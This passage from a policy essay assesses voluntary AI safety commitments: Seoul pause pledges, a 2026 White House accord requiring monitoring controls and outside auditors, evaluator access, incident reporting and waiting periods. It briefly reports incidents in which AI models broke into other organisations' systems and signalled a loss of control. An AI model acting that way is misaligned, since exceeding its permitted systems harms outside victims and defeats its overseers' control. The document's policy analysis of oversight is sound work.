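A company may have scored low because it didn't publish what it did, since most of the commitments didn't require it to publish anything. A high score doesn't show that the promise changed what the company did. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, for example, but they had a commercial reason to do that anyway. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had a clear arrangement for sharing confidential information with the government.

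Companies did worst on protecting model weights, the trained parameters that a thief would need to copy a model. Eleven scored zero and none scored above two-thirds. Wang and colleagues give the average as 17% in their summary and 22.9% in their results. Those scores can't average more than 21%, so 17% must be the correct figure. Some of the eleven may have had good security but preferred not to describe it.

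The researchers recommend that future commitments state exactly what would count as fulfilling them, fit the kind of company that signs, and require evidence that the public can check. The cage-free pledges mostly met those conditions. The White House asked companies to commit "generally" to empowering their safety teams, and nobody could say when a company had done enough.

### Promises to pause

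Sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and China's Zhipu, made a much stronger promise at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Each would publish a safety framework defining the level of risk it considered intolerable, and would not develop or release a model if it couldn't keep the risks below that level. On paper, this was a conditional pause with signatories in both the United States and China.

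Four more companies joined later. METR counted 12 companies with published frameworks in early 2025, soon after the deadline, though xAI's was only a draft. So about 60% of the signatories had published a framework, the part of the commitment that anyone could check. The promise to stop is harder to assess, because each company chose its own thresholds and judged for itself whether a model had crossed them.

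Anthropic had made a similar promise in 2023, in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, but dropped it when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new version relies more on published safety plans and risk reports.

The change is a serious warning for campaigners, because Anthropic was the developer most likely to keep such a promise. It had written the policy itself and wanted a reputation for caution. The pledge required no sacrifice while the danger was distant, and Anthropic withdrew it when competition made it harder to keep. But the pledge was public, so everyone could see Anthropic withdraw it. Anthropic then delayed its next model in November, though no policy required it to, which suggests that the written pledge mattered less than its leaders' views at the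 time.

### The White House accord of September 2026

President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The six were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's AI company, now part of SpaceX. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes a single page with four layers of oversight:

- controls that monitor models in training and use, and stop them from breaking into other systems
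- an internal team that checks the controls and fixes problems
- an outside auditor or evaluator that checks them too
- an independent board committee that receives the reports

Meta signed the accord even though its leaders hadn't endorsed pacing. But the accord doesn't ask anyone to pause or slow down. It also names no common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, so each company can choose how strictly outsiders examine it.

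The accord became more precise on 3 December, when officials met the signatories. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December. They also committed to minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, and said they would aim to have a board committee review their compliance by then. Campaigners can now ask each company who its auditor is, and if a company hasn't answered in January, treat it as having missed the deadline.

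OpenAI's work with evaluators shows how a company can narrow a loosely worded promise. In September Altman promised evaluators the kind of access an employee has. OpenAI's announcement in November instead tied its evaluations to the accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI has plausibly met the accord's terms but has not kept Altman's promise.

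Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) points out that OpenAI will choose which of its staff Apollo Research can speak to, and that it acknowledged in a footnote that METR's work would be narrower than METR had proposed. OpenAI does give assessors source code, training data and unfinished models where an evaluation needs them. But the phrase "employee-like" never specified which systems, which staff or how much time. A campaign that had written those details into its demand could now say exactly what was missing.

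### Five demands compared

The ratings in this table are judgements. "Visibility" means how easily outsiders could tell that a company had broken its promise.

| Demand | Cost to the developer | Visibility | Dependence on rivals | Could one firm adopt it alone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access for outside evaluators | Low | High for whether they have access, lower for what the company withholds | Low | Yes |
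| Public incident reports | Low in money, higher in legal risk | Medium | Low | Yes |
| Published conditions for pausing | Low until a model meets them, then high | High for the text, low for whether a model has met them | High once they apply | Yes, but it may withdraw them |
| Waiting period before a new model helps build its successor | Low for two weeks, higher for months | Low without evaluators | Medium | Yes, if short |
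| Pledge to stop if named rivals stop | Low until the rivals stop, then high | High for the text, low for the stop itself | Total | It could promise alone, but not trigger the stop |

Evaluator access is the easiest demand to win, partly because companies see it as an alternative to slowing down. They can keep training while the evaluators work. The main drawback for them is the risk to trade secrets. CNA reported in October that Anthropic is developing three levels of access, and that only the upper two let evaluators publish without Anthropic's approval. So a campaign could ask other developers for Anthropic's third level, which METR has, instead of arguing over what "deep access" means.

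Public incident reports would take little work to write, but a company's lawyers might object because each report could become evidence in a lawsuit like the one California filed against OpenAI in November. The state's attorney general said the attack on Hugging Face was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. The AI Futures Project doubts that companies will voluntarily share much information about risk, because doing so isn't in their competitive interest. However, OpenAI and Anthropic have both published accounts of models that broke into other organisations.

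A useful demand would set a deadline for reporting an incident, such as 30 days after the company discovers that a model has gone outside its permitted systems. An outside victim that noticed the break-in could expose a missing report. If the incident stayed on the company's own computers, outsiders would know about it only if an evaluator or employee told them.

Of the smaller commitments, a promise to pause under stated conditions has the strongest link to an actual pause. OpenAI's "Critical" threshold contributed to its halt in August, though Anthropic abandoned its broader promise before it was needed. To make such a promise harder to abandon, a campaign could ask that an outside evaluator decide whether a model has met the conditions, and that the company give six months' notice before weakening the promise. The notice period would stop a company from changing its promise in the same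 week that a model met the conditions.

The waiting period is newer. Anthropic plans to try a 14-day wait between finishing an advanced model and using it in research to improve later ones, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. During the wait, researchers can go on using the previous model, so the company loses only the extra speed that the new one would have given them. If the new model makes research *s* times as fast as the old one does, a wait of *W* days costs:

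days of progress lost = *W* × (1 − 1/*s*)

Suppose a new model speeds up research by 10%, so that *s* is 1.1. A developer that waits 14 days then loses just over one day of progress, and one that waits 90 days loses about eight. If the new model doubles the speed of research, the same waits lose seven days and 45. The rule therefore slows developers only a little while AI contributes little to its own development, and much more if AI starts to improve itself quickly. The AI Futures Project makes this point about its own nine-month version of the rule. People who doubt rapid self-improvement will happen should expect to lose little by agreeing to the rule.

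A two-week wait could also give evaluators time to test a model before the company used it to develop its successor. But a company could evade part of the wait by giving the new model research tasks and calling them tests. Campaigners would need evaluators in place before they could rely on a promise to wait.

A pledge to stop if named rivals stop would come closest to the pause that campaigners want, but it is the easiest to sign insincerely. A company that expects Meta never to sign can promise to stop if Meta stops, and carry on indefinitely. Antitrust law also makes this pledge riskier than the others. The AI Futures Project thinks that once companies trust the same risk assessments, they might slow down in small steps, each responding to the others. It considers this very fragile, because one company that broke away could set them all racing again.

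I would have a campaign start by asking each developer to let an outside evaluator answer one narrow question. The promise could read: "From 1 July 2027, an outside evaluator with access to our computing records will report publicly every three months whether we have begun pretraining a new frontier model." The commitment has a start date, the question has a yes-or-no answer, and the company doesn't have to stop anything. If a developer objected that the timing of its training runs is a commercial secret, the evaluator could publish each report a month late. If the company later agreed to pause, a way to check its pretraining would already exist.

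### Do small wins lead to larger ones?

Amodei believes that good practices spread because companies compete for staff and reputation, which he calls a "Race to the Top". His best recent example is the promise to admit outside evaluators. Anthropic made it on 12 September, and Altman matched it that day. Seventeen days later, the accord committed six companies to a weaker standard, which required only some form of outside evaluation.

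Voluntary practices have also become law. Several developers published safety frameworks voluntarily before California made them compulsory for large developers in 2025. Companies that already do something have less reason to oppose a law requiring it, and may welcome one that makes their competitors do it too. In the egg industry, corporate pledges and laws influenced each other. California voters approved a law on hens' living space in 2008, before most corporate cage-free pledges, and a stricter one in 2018, after many companies had made them.

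Voluntary promises can also give politicians a reason not to legislate. The companies that signed the 2023 White House commitments said they would follow them until regulations on the same issues took effect. More than three years later, Congress hasn't passed any such rules for frontier AI. When the accord appeared, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Crowell & Moring note that in June the president had ordered a voluntary scheme for the government itself to examine frontier models before release. They say the accord seemed to move towards lighter oversight.

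Even so, the accord probably didn't prevent a law. Trump had rejected new AI rules before the companies signed, and some members of Congress kept asking for much stricter ones afterwards. Representative Greg Casar, who wants to ban superintelligent AI, wrote in response to Amodei's November essay, "Blog posts are nice. Laws are better" (Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*).

A weak law could do more damage than a weak promise, because it can override stronger laws. In autumn 2026, Anthropic circulated a draft federal bill that would have replaced some state rules on AI safety. Mowshowitz argues in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that the federal standard offered in exchange was too weak. Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the company wanted to override state law only narrowly and would revise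 the text. Amodei's November proposal was a clear change from that draft, because it would let states go further.

Amodei also welcomed the accord but warned that a single company breaking its voluntary commitments could put the public at risk, InfoCom reports. Campaigners could use that argument to ask each company that accepts a smaller demand to publicly support making the same rule compulsory, without weakening state law. A company that had already accepted the rule would lose little by agreeing, and would find it harder to tell Congress later that its promise made a law unnecessary.
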